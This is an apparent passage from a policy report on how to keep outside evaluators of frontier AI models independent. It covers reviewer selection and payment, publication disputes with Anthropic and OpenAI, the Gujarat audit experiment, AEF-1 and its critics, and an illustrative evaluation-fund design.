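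None of the four industries had competitors judge a new product in the weeks before it went on sale. Auditors review working papers from the previous year's audits, INPO visits plants that have run for decades, and FINRA examines trades that have already happened. Reactors also produce steady evidence of how well they are run, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, while an unreleased model has no record with customers. These precedents therefore support reviewing how a developer works more than reviewing an unreleased model. Competitors could check, for instance, whether a company investigates its own incidents properly or lets safety staff delay a launch.

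AI companies are also much less vulnerable to each other's problems than the utilities were. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, which hurt utilities that had done nothing wrong. When Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026, OpenAI's comparable models stayed on the market, although OpenAI later came under pressure too. An executive could reasonably conclude that a competitor's trouble with the government might bring in customers.

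## Rules to keep reviewers independent

American audit firms often changed reviewers after a bad peer review, which gave reviewers a reason to be lenient. A rule against firms choosing their own reviewers would have removed that reason. Rules can also govern who pays, who may publish, whom the reviewer may work for, and who checks the reviewer's work. Each of these five kinds of rule prevents a particular form of capture but has drawbacks.

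### Five levers

When a developer chooses its own reviewer, evaluators compete for its business, and a reputation for leniency helps them win it. An outside body can end that competition by assigning reviewers, preferably at random. A lottery could, however, assign biology specialists to test a model's hacking ability. Separate lotteries for each specialty would fix that, but if only three teams in the country can test for biological risks, a developer can build close relationships with all three.

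A developer that pays its reviewer can reward a mild report with a larger contract, even if somebody else made the first appointment. A fixed fee from a common fund prevents this. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because the philanthropy that has helped to fill the funding gap so far is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead calls for an independent organisation that would both accredit and fund evaluators. That seems safer, because companies that run a fund can jointly withhold money from it, as American audit firms did when they refused to pay for an investigation of their own independence. Under either plan, somebody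 has to set the fee, and testing will be superficial if the fee is too low.

A reviewer's right to publish stops a developer from hiding a bad result. It also makes leniency riskier for the reviewer, because outsiders can later compare the report with how the model behaves. But a detailed report can reveal a developer's methods to its competitors or show attackers how to get around the model's safeguards.

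Rules on shares and jobs deal with reviewers' personal interests. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year may soften a report, whoever chose and paid for the review. But these rules also shrink the pool of reviewers. Suppose 60 people can lead a serious test, and 30 of them worked for one of five developers in the past four years, six for each. Barring those who worked for the developer under review would exclude six people, and extending the rule to its competitors would exclude all 30.

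A second team can also repeat a sample of the reviews. This catches carelessness, as well as leniency that can't be detected from reviewers' contracts or careers. It costs more money and gives more people access to the model, and it works only if the second team is independent of both the first team and the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such rules work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year field experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment tested three of the levers together: choice, payment and re-checks.

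Gujarat had required yearly environmental audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. The plants in the experiment hired and paid private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (then $200 to $300). Taking the measurements cost far more, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

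The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants in the old system reported paying their auditors about 24,000. Technical staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

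Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The figures were worse for airborne particles. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures.

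Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The plants also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

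Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that dishonest reports came mainly from the incentives rather than from a few bad firms. For AI, screening evaluators' backgrounds would therefore probably achieve less than changing who chooses and pays them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

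The main difficulty for AI is that two honest teams can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon, whereas a pollution reading has a right answer that a second laboratory can find with the same instrument. Gujarat's regulator could also act on an honest report, and in the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. But a second test of a model could be a fairer check on the first, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's waste water changes from day to day.

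### Auditors under the White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 will hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. Stan lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration agreed on 3 December:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team |
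| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing the accord. The AI companies have more freedom than Gujarat's plants had in one respect, because each company writes the standards against which its auditor will check its controls. The plants had to meet a legal limit that somebody else had set.

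The board committee is the most promising part because it lets an auditor report a serious problem to people other than the managers responsible for it. The committee would help more if it also chose the auditor. American law has required listed companies to choose their financial auditors this way since the reforms that followed Enron, and the AI companies could adopt the same rule without waiting for Congress.

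The Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of AISI and CAISI, but the objection describes the accord well. Some companies choose evaluators with fewer financial ties than the accord allows. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from frontier developers. But Anthropic is also working with, and paying, Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic conceded that evaluation should not work this way.

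### The dispute over publication

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the two companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

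The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Anthropic's October announcement gives another reason to keep some information private, which is that it could help malicious actors. These concerns are reasonable, but as another person told Reuters, the information a company most wants to protect can also be what shows how risky its model is. For example, a way to make models improve much faster is both a valuable secret and a safety problem.

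*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It can insist on approving new firms' reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It normally removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts.

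Anthropic's exception for new firms is a weakness, because a new firm has the least reputation and the fewest other clients to rely on if it resists a change. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on from that position. Reuters saw a contract stating that the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some developers can accept much looser terms.

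METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how a compromise works in practice. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose whether anything had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that it could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

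On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that the company did not control METR's verdict. Two weeks earlier, Aswad had asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (*Just Security*, 2026) whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. METR's two reports suggest that it produces some, although readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The evaluators' own ties to the industry therefore matter more than they would if anyone could check the evidence.

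### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, published an open letter in September with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) argues that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Companies could ask for cuts to a report only for a limited time and on listed grounds, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators would be protected from retaliation and have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

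The signatories cite AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as an example of suitable terms. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. AEF-1 sets out conditions that an evaluation should meet, with a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Under section 2.2, the system provider, meaning the company whose model is being tested, must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including a competitor's shares in the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the provider or a direct competitor. AEF-1 therefore rules out control by the company under test, but deals with most other conflicts through disclosure.

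| Lever | Gujarat's new system | White House accord | Forum's letter and AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A lottery | Each company | The letter leaves the choice with companies but urges them to use several evaluators |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Not specified | No payment may depend on the findings |
| Who may publish | The auditor reports to the regulator | The auditor's reports go to a board committee; no public release announced | The evaluator, after limited cuts |
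| Who may be employed | Existing certification rules | An "independent" auditor, with no published definition | Evaluators disclose conflicts |
| Who checks the checker | Colleges re-measure 20% of readings | Nobody announced | Evaluators may share how their conclusions differ |

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules give only an appearance of independence. His first article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced links between AI companies, charities and members of the Forum. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked how people would react if oil companies had similar links to the groups that monitored them. People involved in the Forum's project responded by directing him to AEF-1, and on 3 December he criticised that too.

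Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, first objects that the AEF-1 checklist covers only current jobs. He compares it with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team on the October assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. Under its own policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. That is a better question than the one in AEF-1, though the evaluator still answers it about itself. The Forum could easily add questions about past jobs and pending offers.

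The objection about competitors is more serious. Section 2.2 bars only the company under test from controlling the evaluator, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could control one that tests OpenAI's, as long as each disclosed its shares. The result would be industry peer review labelled as independent evaluation, and the two companies could trade leniency just as they could by reviewing each other directly. Bak-Coleman's real example is much milder. OpenAI chose the company Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still owns the shares.

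He also argues that AEF-1 cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He is right, but no disclosure rule could, since every evaluator a company can drop has the same hope. The Forum's letter partly addresses this by calling for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Removing the incentive would require someone other than the company to choose the evaluator.

His last major objection is that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. His answer is that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. The links he traces do not show that a donor changed any finding, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that evaluators can resist such pressure. Still, disclosing a donor's large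 holdings would take little effort, and readers who cannot see the evidence behind a judgement can fairly ask who paid for it. The Forum does not appear to have published a reply to the second article.

A public authority could eventually set firmer rules. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have.

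### A design in which rivals supply the expertise

Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. A scheme for AI could likewise use competitors' knowledge without letting them decide the outcome. The following design is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

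Suppose five developers release a combined 20 frontier models a year, and each review costs $2 million. Repeating one review in five brings the total to $48 million a year. The developers pay this into a fund under a contract they cannot leave for five years, and an independent board sets the fees.

Every three months, each developer's engineers give the fund new test tasks and notes on weaknesses they have found in their own models. The fund's staff remove the companies' names and add everything to a common pool. The engineers do not learn which model is under review, and they see no results until it is released. This lets the fund use much of their knowledge of where to look without revealing anything to them about a competitor's launch.

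When company A finishes a model, CAISI starts with six accredited evaluators. It excludes one whose leader left A two years ago and another in which company B owns shares, then draws the review team by lot from the remaining four. The team has 30 days with the model and decides which tasks to use. If the model fails a task that came from B, the team runs the task again and checks that it is sound. B's engineers have no say in how much the failure counts.

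The team then writes its report, and A has ten days to ask for cuts on listed grounds. CAISI reads the full version and settles disagreements, and the published report describes any important evidence that is missing. A and the team learn only afterwards whether a second team will repeat the review on a saved copy of the model. If each review has a 20% chance of being repeated, an evaluator that wrote ten lenient reports would have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of facing no repeats. If second teams recognised leniency only half the time, the chance that all ten reports went undetected would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰). As in Gujarat, the fund could pay more to evaluators whose results hold up when repeated. It should reward accuracy, not severity, so that evaluators have no reason to exaggerate.

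B would still have a motive to withhold tasks that its own models fail, because its models will later be tested on the same pool. The fund could pay a reward for each task that reveals a confirmed weakness, but if all five companies' models share a flaw, the companies may all be unwilling to submit a test for it. So evaluators and government bodies would still need to write some of the tests themselves.

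Future jobs for the evaluators' staff would be harder to control. Six evaluators sharing 20 reviews a year would each do about seven in two years, so most would soon have reviewed nearly all five developers. Barring staff from joining any company they had reviewed in the past two years would nearly bar them from the industry, and the fund would have to pay them far more to accept this. Political pressure could also affect the reviews through CAISI, which would run the lottery and rule on cuts to the reports.

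The design also leaves A free to release its model after a bad report. In Gujarat, honest audits went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, which is probably why the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Under this design, an honest report would lead only to bad publicity unless a law or contract added further consequences.
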